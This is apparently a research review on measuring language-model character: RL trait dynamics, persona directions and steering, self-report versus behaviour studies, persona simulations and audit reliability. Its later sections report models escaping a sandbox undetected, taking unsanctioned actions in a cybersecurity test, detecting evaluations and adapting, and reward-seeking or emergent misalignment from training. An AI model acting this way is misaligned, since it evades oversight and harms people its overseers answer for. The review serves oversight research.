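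Sun and colleagues found that prompts can produce a requested personality profile better than merging methods. They set all five traits at once and correlated the requested levels with the measured ones. For interview answers, the average correlation was 0.834 with prompts and 0.646 with the best merging method. This advantage disappeared for word use in short self-descriptions, where the figures were 0.289 and 0.304.

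Trained character should also hold up better when a prompt works against it. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) tested this by repeating an OpenAI experiment with the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The experiment used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely, on scenarios that call for traits such as truthfulness. The model improved in areas the training had not covered and became harder to corrupt with prompts that gave it a bad persona. The effects were much weaker in two other models, perhaps because they had less room to improve or needed better training data.

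In these experiments, trained character had a modest advantage in lasting through a conversation and resisting pressure, but none of them shows that it is equally strong in every context. In the study by Sturgeon and colleagues, for instance, the model fine-tuned as Darwin abandoned the character's belief in the ether as soon as a user questioned it.

### How traits spread in reinforcement learning

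Reinforcement learning can strengthen a trait that nobody set out to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form:

change in average trait ≈ learning rate × covariance(trait, reward)

Suppose a model writes four answers to a coding question. The first two are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the other two earn 0. The answers score 3, 1, 1 and 1 for flattery. The covariance between reward and flattery is (3 + 1)/4 − 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so training makes the model more flattering, even though the reward depended only on correctness. If none of the answers contained any flattery, the covariance would be zero and training could not make the model more flattering.

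The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a related formula for a behaviour that is either present in an answer or absent from it:

gain in log-weight per batch = k × π × A

Here π is the share of answers that show the behaviour, A is how far the average reward for those answers exceeds that for other answers to the same prompt, on a standardised scale, and k is a constant of the training method. Beam's developers found that behaviour after supervised fine-tuning was a useful guide to behaviour after reinforcement learning, but that the frequency of a behaviour could change dramatically. Their predictions were more accurate when they used both π and A.

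This kind of selection could explain why training sometimes produces a general trait and sometimes only a local habit. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to use a trick that works in one training environment, with an A of 0.5, and a general strategy that works in all of them, with an A of 0.1. With two equally common environments, the trick gains an average of 0.25kπ per batch and the general strategy gains 0.1kπ, so the trick spreads faster. With 20 equally common environments, the trick gains only 0.025kπ, while the general strategy still gains 0.1kπ. With five, both gain the same amount.

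Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, develops this approach into a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work across environments, such as working out what earns reward and doing that. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, as long as training is diverse enough. By the same reasoning, developers who want honesty to become a general trait should reward it in many kinds of task, but this variety could also strengthen traits they don't want.

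Evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning made one of OpenAI's models more inclined to please whatever grades it. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with OLMo-3 and did not find the effect. OLMo-3's training may not have been varied enough, or the effect may depend on something else about the model.

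The gain also depends on π, so a general persona that the model already shows fairly often can spread faster than a local habit that it hardly ever shows. This may explain emergent misalignment, which looks like a counterexample because very narrow training produces a broad trait. One result from Wang and colleagues fits this explanation. When they rewarded bad advice, versions of OpenAI's o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the standard versions. Safety training made no clear difference with supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4o, where the model copies answers instead of learning from its own.

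Variety in the bad training data may also affect emergent misalignment. Nadaf kept the amount of bad data fixed and spread it over four subjects instead of one. This raised the probability of misaligned answers by more than the separate effects of the four subjects could explain, though the extra effect was about a tenth of the total. In the answers the models wrote, the rate of misalignment was 26.9 percent with four subjects and averaged 15.4 percent with one, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

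## The same trait in questionnaires, forced choices and open tasks

Most of the studies so far measured a trait with one kind of test, such as an interview that another model scores. People who call themselves outgoing on a questionnaire should also tend to talk more at parties, and Mischel's critique of broad traits began with how weak such links are. Researchers can measure a trait in a language model from the model's activations, its answers to a questionnaire, its choices between fixed options, or its behaviour in a task that never mentions the trait, and these measures often disagree.

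### Big Five directions in Llama 3.3

*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025) looked for a direction for each Big Five trait. Frising and Balcells had Llama 3.3 70B play 406 fictional characters and answer a 50-item personality questionnaire as each one, with a short explanation for each answer. They used the answers to score each character on every trait and the explanations as a description of the character. They then put each description in the system prompt, asked ten unrelated questions and recorded the activations. Some of these questions, such as one about a difficult decision, gave personality room to show, but others, such as one about the primary colours, did not.

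Instead of contrasting two groups of answers, as the standard recipe does, Frising and Balcells used the whole range of scores, with a linear regression:

trait score = w · a + b + error

Here a is the average activation over all characters with the same score, b is a constant and w is the direction. Averaging reduces the effect of any one character's peculiarities.

When the model was prompted to answer in keeping with an adjective, readings along the directions cleanly separated adjectives from opposite ends of each trait, especially in the middle and later layers. But these readings reflect a personality described in the prompt, which may differ from the model's ordinary behaviour.

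The researchers tested steering with a forced choice. The model saw five extraverted statements, such as "I make friends easily", and five introverted ones, and had to pick the five that suited it best. As the steering strength increased, its choices switched from introverted to extraverted in steps. Beyond a strength of 0.4, positive or negative, the model wrote gibberish. The direction computed from the average prompt activations worked most reliably, while the one from the last prompt token didn't steer reliably. The published results cover only extraversion, and half of the statements also appeared in the questionnaire used to derive the directions.

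The effect disappeared when Frising and Balcells added a description of an outgoing character to the prompt; the model then picked extraverted statements at every steering strength. In open writing, such as a reply to an unhappy customer, steering seemed to change little. The researchers judged these texts only by reading them, so they can't say how small the effect was.

A forced choice can make a small push look large. If a model slightly prefers an introverted statement, by 52 to 48 percent, a push that shifts this to 48 to 52 changes its most likely choice. Similar changes to the probabilities of words in a long reply might be hard to notice. The researchers also steered only at the last token of the prompt, and an open answer continues much longer after that point than a list of five statements.

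### A trait score from activations

Questionnaire scores for language models can change a good deal with the wording of the questions. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, proposed to calculate them from activations instead. They prompt a model to show a trait, to avoid it and to answer neutrally, and a judge model rates the first two sets of answers from 0 to 100. The activations then show where the neutral answers lie between these two extremes:

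c = (n · v) / (v · v)

score = rating when avoiding the trait + c × (rating when showing it − rating when avoiding it)

Here v is the difference in average activations between answers that show the trait and answers that avoid it, and n is the difference between neutral answers and answers that avoid it. If the judge rates answers that avoid the trait at 20 and answers that show it at 90, and c is 0.6, the model's score is 20 + 0.6 × 70 = 62.

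"Stable" in the title means the score changes little when researchers reword the test. Ma and colleagues measured each trait with ten sets of questions, and again with ten versions of the role-play instructions. For Qwen-2.5-7B's neuroticism, the standard deviation across the sets of questions was 18.1 points with a 50-item questionnaire, 2.9 when a judge rated open answers and 0.8 with the activation method. The activation method had the smallest spread for every trait in all three models.

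The methods also gave different averages. Llama-3-8B scored 62.5 for conscientiousness on the 50-item questionnaire, 97.7 on open answers and 86.6 from its activations. These gaps are much larger than the spread within any method, so rewording doesn't explain them. The small spread of the activation scores doesn't show which average is right, and Ma and colleagues didn't test whether any of them predicts behaviour.

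The ten versions can give a very steady average, but they all test the model in one setting, so the average is weak evidence of how it behaves in others. The experiments also used mostly single-turn prompts, so they don't show whether the scores stay the same through a long conversation, and the models had only seven or eight billion parameters.

### Self-descriptions that don't predict behaviour

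*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models' self-reports with their behavior. The models filled in questionnaires on the Big Five and self-control, then completed tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, they chose how many of 32 cards to turn over after being told that some carried penalties. To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked the models about a moral dilemma, then asked again after a user had given the opposite opinion. Other tasks measured stereotyping and how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy.

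Only about 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52 percent went in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The largest Qwen model was the only one clearly above chance, with 82 percent of its links in the predicted direction.

A prompt that described an agreeable persona greatly raised the models' ratings of their own agreeableness. In people, agreeableness tends to go with sycophancy, but the prompt had only a small or undetectable effect on the models' sycophantic behavior, depending on which of three ways it was written.

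These results are weaker evidence against stable dispositions than they seem. Han and colleagues estimated the links separately for each model, from 27 runs that differed in system prompt, random seed and temperature (how much chance affects the choice of words). A psychologist would instead compare different people. If a model had a completely fixed character and rated itself the same in all 27 runs, those ratings could not correlate with anything. Post-training had made self-ratings less variable for five of the six traits, which makes any link harder to detect.

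In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared 25 models. They turned questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into 2,262 situational judgement tests, which are short dilemmas with two possible actions. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. The models gave advice in their own words, and a judge model matched each response to one of the two actions.

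The researchers also reworded the questionnaire statements to describe the advice a model gives. For example, a statement about putting yourself in the shoes of someone who has upset you became one about recommending this to others. They then compared the self-ratings with the advice only for dilemmas on which people disagreed, because a model that rates itself as cautious may still have good reason to recommend quick action when it is obviously needed.

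All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This mismatch is hard to interpret because a midpoint rating doesn't have to correspond to impulsive advice in half of these dilemmas. Comparing the models with each other avoids this problem. If self-ratings were informative, models that rated themselves as more impulsive should have given more impulsive advice, but they often didn't.

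### Priming and disposition

A questionnaire can also change the behaviour it is supposed to predict. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 11 models a questionnaire and a task, either in the same conversation or in separate ones. In separate conversations, the model couldn't see its questionnaire answers during the task.

The researchers suspected that the Big Five were too broad to predict behaviour in specific tasks. In people, such traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour at more than 0.20, whereas a stated intention to do something correlates with doing it at about 0.47. They therefore asked the model about the coming task, for example whether it intended to turn over cards carefully in this card game. Each questionnaire described one of two policies. For sycophancy, these were relying on one's own judgement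 and deferring to others when uncertain. The researchers did not tell the model to act on its answers.

The first two columns of results show how well self-reports predicted behaviour. The last two show how well self-reports and behaviour each matched between the two conditions:

| Task | Prediction, same conversation | Prediction, separate conversations | Repeatability of self-reports | Repeatability of behaviour |
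|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Kocielnik and colleagues computed each correlation within one model, over about 54 runs (27 combinations of settings, each with two policies), and then pooled the results for the 11 models. The correlation of 0.47 for sycophancy therefore means that when a given model endorsed a policy more strongly, its behaviour in the same run tended to fit that policy better. It doesn't show that models which reported more independence were more independent than other models.

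For sycophancy, this link came from priming, the influence of earlier text on a later response. When the models had answered questions about independent judgement earlier in the same conversation, they almost never gave way to the other opinion. When the task came in a separate conversation, several of these models gave way 75 to 100 percent of the time. Their self-reports stayed fairly similar but no longer predicted their behaviour.

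The researchers also compared 297 pairs of runs that differed only in which policy the questionnaire described. If intentions guided behaviour, pairs with a larger difference in stated intention should also show a larger difference in how often the model gave way, but the correlation was −0.02. Even within one conversation, the link seems to come mainly from the policy the model had just read about.

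The correlation of −0.07 does not show that these models lack a disposition to be sycophantic, because the researchers scored behaviour by how well it fitted the policy in the questionnaire. A model that gave way every time it did the task in a fresh conversation would score 1 in every run about deferring and 0 in every run about independence. If it endorsed independence more strongly than deferring, its self-reports and behaviour would correlate negatively, even though its behaviour never changed.

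The same scoring may explain why the repeatability of sycophantic behaviour was strongly negative in some models, reaching −0.96 in one. A model that never gives way after a questionnaire but always gives way without one would score 1 and 0 for the two policies with the questionnaire and 0 and 1 without it, so the correlation would be exactly −1. This would show that the questionnaire had a large effect, but the model could still behave identically in every fresh conversation. Researchers would have to repeat the task several times without a questionnaire to find out.

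Honesty looks more like a disposition that self-reports can detect. In this task, a model answered factual questions, stated its confidence and later reviewed it. The correlation between its attitude and its behaviour fell only from 0.67 to 0.53 when the researchers measured them in separate conversations. But the pooled figure describes few of the models well, since the separate-conversation correlation was 0.86 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, 0.95 for Qwen 235B and 0.97 for Llama 3.3 70B, and at most 0.15 for seven others. Because the two honesty policies weren't opposites, the matched-pair check also couldn't rule out a general habit of agreeing with whatever the questionnaire described.

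Behaviour was most repeatable for implicit bias, measured by how readily a model paired social groups with stereotyped words. Models endorsed unbiased sorting in self-reports but still made stereotyped pairings. A behaviour can evidently be very stable even when the model's description of it is wrong.

Another version of the experiment replaced the different settings with 30 character descriptions. Self-reports became more repeatable in three-quarters of the combinations of model and task, but they still didn't predict behaviour in any model where they had failed to before. For honesty, the correlation between conversations fell to 0.38.

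Within a model, Big Five scores barely predicted behavior on the tasks, even in the same conversation, with correlations of at most 0.07 on the three tasks other than implicit bias. Across models, though, higher average neuroticism scores went with less risk-taking, as they do in people. But this comparison covered only 11 models and tested eight links between traits and tasks, and another strong link, between openness and implicit bias, ran opposite to the expected direction.

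### Simulated people who hardly change

Other research finds that models are too consistent. Companies and researchers now use models to simulate groups of people, usually by giving each simulated person a fixed written profile. To measure how much real people vary, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, built a dataset called Chameleon from three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users, each post from a different community. GPT-4o estimated 26 psychological scores from features of each post.

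They reported that 26 to 28 percent of the variance in these scores lay between users and the rest within them. Chance alone would produce a similar share. Even if users had no lasting differences, their three-post averages would vary, with a third of the variance of single posts. With the full variance within users added to the total, the share between users would be (1/3) / (1/3 + 1), or 25 percent. The later study *Personas Are Not People* corrected for this noise and found that only about 1 percent of the variance lay between users for the Big Five.

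Harry and colleagues scored every post in two ways, one based on word lists and the other on patterns that a language model found. The two scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.06 on average. With measures this noisy, nearly all the variance would fall within users however stable their traits were, so it would be just as wrong to conclude that people have almost no lasting traits.

*Personas Are Not People* then had Claude Haiku 4.5 play each Reddit user in the communities where that user had posted. With a fixed profile, differences between simulated users accounted for 91 percent of the variance. Naming the community in the prompt reduced this to 80 percent. These figures aren't fully comparable with those for real users, because the model rated its traits directly, while the human scores came from noisy analysis of posts. But 91 percent is also far above the 18 to 33 percent found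 when people rate their own behaviour through the day. A model whose prompt describes it as outgoing will usually rate itself as outgoing, whatever the setting.

A third version replaced the fixed profile with what the study calls person-in-context simulation. It chose an identity state for each user and community, and the model acted out that state. This lowered the average share between users to 28.5 percent, but the share varied widely by trait. It was 2 percent for extraversion, 59 percent for conscientiousness and −25 percent for neuroticism. A real share can't be negative, so the neuroticism figure must come from error in the estimate.

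### Variation in the right places

A simulation can have the right amount of variation and still give it to the wrong people. To check for this, researchers can calculate what is particular to one person in one situation:

remainder = score − person's average − situation's average + overall average

Suppose Ana scores 5 for talkativeness at a party and 3 in a seminar, while Ben scores 3 in both. Ana's average is 4, the party's average is 4 and the overall average is 3.5. We would expect Ana to score 4 + 4 − 3.5 = 4.5 at the party, given her general level and the effect of parties. She scores 5, so her remainder is 0.5. If such remainders repeat over time, they form an if-then profile.

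None of the simulations reproduced these patterns. The correlation between simulated and real remainders was 0.026 with fixed profiles, 0.025 when the prompt named the community and 0.004 with identity states. The test could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.04 or higher, so it can't show which version was best.

*Personas Are Not People* also contains a proof that fixed profiles can't reproduce this part of behaviour. A simulated person's response depends only on the profile, the situation and random noise. If neither the profile nor the choice of situation contains information about the person's particular reactions, the response can match them only by chance. The proof is valid for a model of any size, but a fixed profile that described how Ana behaves at parties and in seminars would violate its assumptions. The result is therefore more a limit on profiles that list only general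 traits than on language models.

A second test used a published survey in which 829 Black adults in the United States each rated one of four advertisements for a clinical trial. Relative to another advertisement, the one about managing blood pressure tended to get less favourable responses both from people who trusted the healthcare system and from people who distrusted it than from the neutral group. All six coefficients for this pattern, two for each of three questions, were negative.

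The human and simulated coefficients can be compared only by sign and pattern, not by size, because they are on different scales. The survey's coefficients are in log-odds, so a coefficient of −0.5 multiplies the odds of a more favourable rating by about 0.61. In the simulation, which uses rating points, the same coefficient means a rating half a point lower on a five-point scale.

Fixed profiles matched five of the six signs, but adding one sentence about the advertisement's theme reduced this to none. Identity states matched two, while random guessing would match three on average. In the version with identity states, simulated people with more trust generally gave higher ratings, as expected. However, the simulation did not reproduce how this effect should differ between advertisements, which is a pattern across situations.

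### Too consistent and too inconsistent

Compared with people, a model can rate itself more consistently across situations but behave less consistently with those ratings. Suppose a prompt tells a model to play a shy man. When researchers ask how talkative he is at work, with strangers and with old friends, the model may give nearly the same rating each time, although many shy people talk freely with old friends. In a task with a partner, the same model may behave much like one told to play an outgoing man.

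Models' answers also vary little without a persona. When Taubenfeld and colleagues asked for advice on dilemmas that divided people evenly, a model's 20 answers to the same dilemma usually agreed more than 90 percent of the time. Answers from ten models of different families agreed at least 83 percent of the time. Because this is agreement on one dilemma at a time, it doesn't show that a model that gives assertive advice about a colleague will do the same about a landlord.

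Both patterns could arise because a model's answer depends most on the text in its context that is most relevant to the question. A persona description is directly relevant to a question about shyness, so it largely determines the self-rating. It has little bearing on how many cards to turn over, so the game's instructions matter more. Questions about independent judgement are directly relevant to whether to give way to another opinion, and they changed that behaviour within the same conversation. The character description that cancelled the steering of Llama 3.3 also fits this explanation, though none of these studies tested the explanation across all the tasks.

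If the explanation is right, the amount of variation should depend on a model's context as well as its weights. PTCBench, a benchmark for how personality scores change with context, found small shifts in plain models but large ones in some agent systems. These systems add their own instructions and other text to the model's context, so the same weights could look steady in a questionnaire and changeable in a product.

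## What an audit of model character can conclude

An auditor who tests a model in one setting can't assume that the result holds elsewhere. Zeng and colleagues carried out the widest audit using persona directions so far, covering 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Such an audit would need further evidence before anyone could call its findings dispositions.

### Fifty-three traits in two models

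The traits came from four domains: how a clinician treats patients, general style and disposition, the teaching of young children, and agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks by itself. Zeng and colleagues wrote 40 questions per trait. The models answered without steering and then with increasingly strong steering towards the trait, and gpt-oss-20b judged from 0 to 100 how strongly the answers showed it. Two numbers decided each trait's label:

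baseline = average score without steering

gain = average score at the strongest steering − baseline

A trait counted as natural if its baseline was at least 70 and its gain at most 10. It counted as steerable if its baseline was below 70 and its gain at least 10, provided the score tended to rise with steering strength in at least one layer. It counted as intractable if both numbers were low, or if the researchers could not extract a usable direction. For example, a trait that goes from 85 to 88 is natural, one that goes from 20 to 60 is steerable, and one that goes from 20 to 24 is intractable.

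These are the counts, with "evil" included among the intractable traits of gpt-oss-20b:

| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B: natural / steerable / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural / steerable / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| General | 19 | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 5 |
| Teaching | 8 | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Agentic | 9 | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |
| All | 53 | 24 / 28 / 1 | 29 / 18 / 6 |

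The labels are rough, since moving the gain cutoff to 5 or 15 changes up to ten of them in each model. The definitions also leave out any trait with a high baseline that still rises by more than 10. The researchers counted one such trait as steerable: optimism in gpt-oss-20b, which had a baseline of 76.0 and a gain of 10.3.

A board-certified psychologist who had not seen the results judged seven of the 17 clinician traits desirable. All six traits that were natural in both models were among the seven, and none of the ten undesirable traits was natural. The psychologist's judgments therefore matched the results for 16 of the 17 traits. The exception was an exploratory stance, meaning a habit of asking open questions, which the psychologist considered desirable in moderation. If the six natural traits had been chosen at random, the chance that all six were desirable would be about 1 in 1,800.

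The match is good evidence that the models' defaults follow common ideas of good clinical manner. It is weaker evidence about anything subtler, because the list includes traits with names like "premature reassurance" and "boundary-violating", which few experts would call desirable. Only one psychologist took part.

The "evil" direction shows that a trait can appear "intractable" partly because of the extraction method. Extraction had failed on gpt-oss-20b itself, but adding the direction from a fine-tuned variant brought its answers to an average evil score of 61.6 at the most effective setting, with a standard deviation of 44.4. Scores between 0 and 100 with that average can't have a standard deviation above 48.6, so most answers must have been close to either end of the scale. When the model still refused, its reasoning often began to move towards harmful content, then flagged this and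 changed course.

### Defaults in single exchanges

Each question in this audit was a single message with no earlier conversation. The baseline measures what a model does by default in that setting, and the gain measures what it can be pushed to do. Neither measures how consistently the model behaves across different kinds of situations.

The design also ties most traits to one setting. The models showed empathy when replying to medical patients and patience when replying to children. Nobody tested whether they were equally patient with a colleague who kept changing a specification, so "patient" here means patient with young pupils. Researchers would have to measure each trait in several domains to separate it from the setting.

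Even within one setting, very different scores can produce the same average. A baseline of 80 could mean that a model scored 80 on all 40 questions, or 100 on 32 of them and 0 on the other eight. Zeng and colleagues kept the scores for individual questions for only 22 of the 53 traits. A trait with a baseline above 90 also has to count as natural, because its score can't rise by more than 10.

Most of the information in the labels comes from ordinary answers, produced without a persona direction. A lower-compute screen that predicts the label mainly from the baseline agreed with the full procedure on 49 of 53 traits in Qwen and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. The direction adds a measure of capacity, but this measure is incomplete because the study had no random directions for comparison and gpt-oss-20b judged both its own answers and Qwen's.

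Capacities measured one at a time also don't predict how traits combine. When the researchers steered Qwen towards two general traits at once, both traits scored more than 20 points below their separate maximums in 40 of the 171 pairs. All 40 pairs consisted of steerable traits, with no natural traits among them, which suggests that defaults are harder to disturb in this way.

### What each kind of result would mean

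A model's position along a persona direction is trait-like if it stays at about the same level, relative to other models, in most situations. If later measurements show that it does, one careful assessment before release would also apply in deployment for as long as the weights stay the same. The auditor could use whichever situations were easiest to set up.

If positions are state-like and change with each message, a pre-release test can still estimate how often a model will be in a given state, just as Fleeson's weekly averages were steady even though single moments varied. But it can't predict when the model will be in that state, so a developer who needs to step in at the right moment has to monitor the model while people use it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for a similar shift, from tests before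 deployment towards staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). In one of its simulations, a monitor saw an agent's actions but not its reasoning. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Anthropic's frontier model Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped from the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused, and AISI tested a pre-release version without safeguards.

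The same report describes models that solve harder problems without writing down their working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the previous best was about six minutes. Readings along persona directions don't depend on what a model writes, so they could give auditors some of the information that the written output leaves out. Auditors would need to check the readings first, because the meaning of a direction can change with the context.

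If positions follow if-then profiles, the audit has to include the situations that matter. A model might be candid with programmers but flatter grieving users, and no number of tests with programmers would reveal the flattery. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a similar distinction for misalignment. It argues separately that "pervasive" unknown severe misalignment is very unlikely and that the expected harm from the "context-dependent" kind is low. It lists as a limitation that some context-dependent forms may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

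### Claims and situations

An audit that could tell these cases apart would start with the claim it is supposed to support, because different claims need different data. "The new model flatters less than the old one" is about rank, while "The model endorses a false medical belief in under 1 percent of conversations" is about level in one kind of situation. To support the second claim with 95 percent confidence, an auditor who sees no failures needs 299 independent conversations, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

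The claim also has to specify which system it covers, because a product includes more than the model's weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both names refer to one underlying model, and that Fable has strong safeguards for general release. Anthropic's system card for the earlier Mythos 5.1 reports that safety instructions in the system prompt of its chat product, claude.ai, improved how the model handled harmful requests. Results from claude.ai therefore may not apply to a company that writes its own system prompt, and nor may results from a model whose developer has capped its position along a persona direction.

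An audit can use two kinds of situations. Tinhof and Mayer distinguish random situations, whose features the researcher neither chooses nor records, from fixed situations, which the researcher defines in advance and presents to everyone. A random sample of real conversations is a good basis for claims about average behaviour. Fixed situations are better for rare but serious cases, which a random sample would mostly miss.

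Fixed situations should be defined by features that models react to, as the children at the summer camp reacted to teasing. For a chat model, these may include a user who is distressed, disagrees with it or asks about its inner life. Earlier findings suggest adding long conversations, languages other than English, and prompts that assign a persona. Without these, the score would be steadier but would cover less of what the model does.

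### Checking the direction in every situation

An audit that uses a persona direction to measure a model's character has to test that direction in every situation where it measures. In each situation, the auditor could extract the direction twice, from separate sets of prompts. The direction from the original setting should agree with these two about as well as they agree with each other.

Even if the directions agree, the offset and slope that link the readings to the trait could differ between situations. To check this, the auditor needs another measure of the trait, such as how often the model drops a correct answer when a user objects. If the slope is negative in one situation, the auditor should leave its readings out of the average.

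Using several methods would also show which results depend on the method. The full model that Tinhof and Mayer explain requires at least two methods, with at least two measures each, and estimates lasting differences between methods instead of treating them as error. It generally needs 300 to 500 people. Auditors will rarely have hundreds of unrelated language models, so a simpler analysis of variance is more realistic.

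### Separating the variance

In that analysis, several models face the same situations several times each. Every score is a sum:

score = overall average + model + situation + model-by-situation + residual

The model part is how far one model's general level differs from the average. The situation part is a situation's effect on all the models. The model-by-situation part is a model's own reaction to that situation, which an if-then profile describes. The residual is whatever changes when the auditor repeats the same test on the same model, including the random choice of words.

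Suppose, with invented numbers, that these parts account for shares of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 of the total variance. If all models face the same n situations once each, the situation part is the same for all of them and doesn't affect their ranking. The reliability of the ranking is then:

reliability = model / (model + (model-by-situation + residual) / n)

With one situation, this is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or 0.29. With ten, it is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05), or 0.80. This is the same averaging that the Spearman-Brown formula describes. Repeating a test in one situation helps much less, because it reduces only the residual:

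| Design | Runs per model | Reliability of the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| One situation, one run | 1 | 0.29 |
| One situation, ten runs | 10 | 0.38 |
| Ten situations, one run each | 10 | 0.80 |
| Ten situations, ten runs each | 100 | 0.86 |
| Forty situations, one run each | 40 | 0.94 |

If the auditor tests only one situation, the reliability can't exceed 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3), or 0.40, no matter how many runs they add. Forty situations with one run each rank the models better than ten situations with ten runs each, and take 40 runs instead of 100.

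An auditor who wants only a ranking could stop there, but telling whether a surprising score is a lasting reaction or an accident requires repeated runs of each situation. With five runs per situation, the spread between runs of the same test gives the residual variance, 0.2. After averaging the five runs and removing the general effects of models and situations, the auditor should find a remaining variance of about 0.3 + 0.2/5, or 0.34. Subtracting the residual's 0.04 leaves 0.3 for the model-by-situation part.

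The situation part of the variance matters again when people compare scores from different audits. If two developers test their models in different situations, one model may score better only because its situations were easier. Reliability then falls to 0.20 for one situation and to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/10), or 0.71, for ten. Character scores in different companies' reports usually have this problem.

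### A reliable average and a dangerous exception

Suppose an auditor tests two models in ten situations and scores them from 0 to 100 for harmful flattery. One scores 20 in every situation. The other scores 90 when a user describes a delusion and 10 in the other nine situations. Their averages are 20 and 18, so the second model ranks as slightly safer. This ranking may be perfectly repeatable, with both models getting the same scores next month.

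High reliability means that the average separates the models well. It doesn't mean that any model behaves close to its average. With the invented variance shares, the ten-situation average correlates with a model's own level in one new situation at:

0.2 / √(0.25 × 0.5) ≈ 0.57

Here 0.25 is the variance of the averages and 0.5 is the variance of the models' levels in the new situation. Averaging over infinitely many situations would raise the correlation only to 0.63. An auditor worried about particular situations should therefore report the score for each one, and the worst score, alongside the average.

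The dangerous situation may also be missing from the test. If 1 in 100 kinds of conversation brings out the behaviour, a test of ten kinds chosen at random will miss it about 90 percent of the time. Even in the right situation, one run may not be enough. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a July 2026 cybersecurity test by AISI. At that rate, a single run would look acceptable 79 percent of the time, and an auditor would need 13 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the behaviour.

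The best design for ranking models covers many situations with few repeats. This makes it poor at finding rare failures, which requires many repeats in the situations that seem most dangerous. An auditor with a fixed number of runs could first test each situation once or twice, then use the remaining runs on those with high or uneven scores.

### When there is only one model

Most audits before a release cover a single model, so the auditor can't estimate the variance between models, which is the numerator of the reliability formula. The auditor also can't separate the situation's usual effect on models from this model's own reaction, so the two shares of 0.3 merge into one share of 0.6. If the model becomes warmer when users are sad, for example, the auditor can't tell whether other models would do the same.

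Adding other models for comparison only partly solves this, because the result then depends on which models the auditor chooses. If a few models with deliberately extreme characters raised the variance between models from 0.2 to 0.6, the reliability from one situation would rise from 0.29 to 0.55, even though the audited model had not changed. Comparing the audited model with its predecessor and main competitors at least reflects a choice that users face.

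For safety, though, the auditor often doesn't need to compare the model with others. A claim about level can rest on one model's average, with a margin of error based on how much its scores vary between situations. In the example, the average over ten random situations has a standard error of √(0.8 / 10), or 0.28 on a scale where single scores have a standard deviation of 1. A repeated pattern of highs and lows also helps a developer predict what the model will do, even if every model shares the pattern and it therefore isn't evidence of an individual character.

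Either kind of claim holds only until the model is fine-tuned, because a few thousand examples can change its character. An auditor can retest the new version in the same situations, which cancels out most differences between situations. With ten runs before and ten after, the change in one situation has a standard error of √(0.2/10 + 0.2/10), or 0.20, so a shift of 0.5 would usually be noticeable. The auditor would also need to extract the direction again, because fine-tuning can make the old one useless.

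### The evaluation as a situation

Every situation in an audit is a test. If a model can detect this, it may behave differently than it would outside a test, and the audit cannot show the difference. Late-2026 models often can detect tests. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs (凤凰网科技). OpenAI says its newer models often detect tests (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). Researchers found the same ability in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (Constantin, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, 2026).

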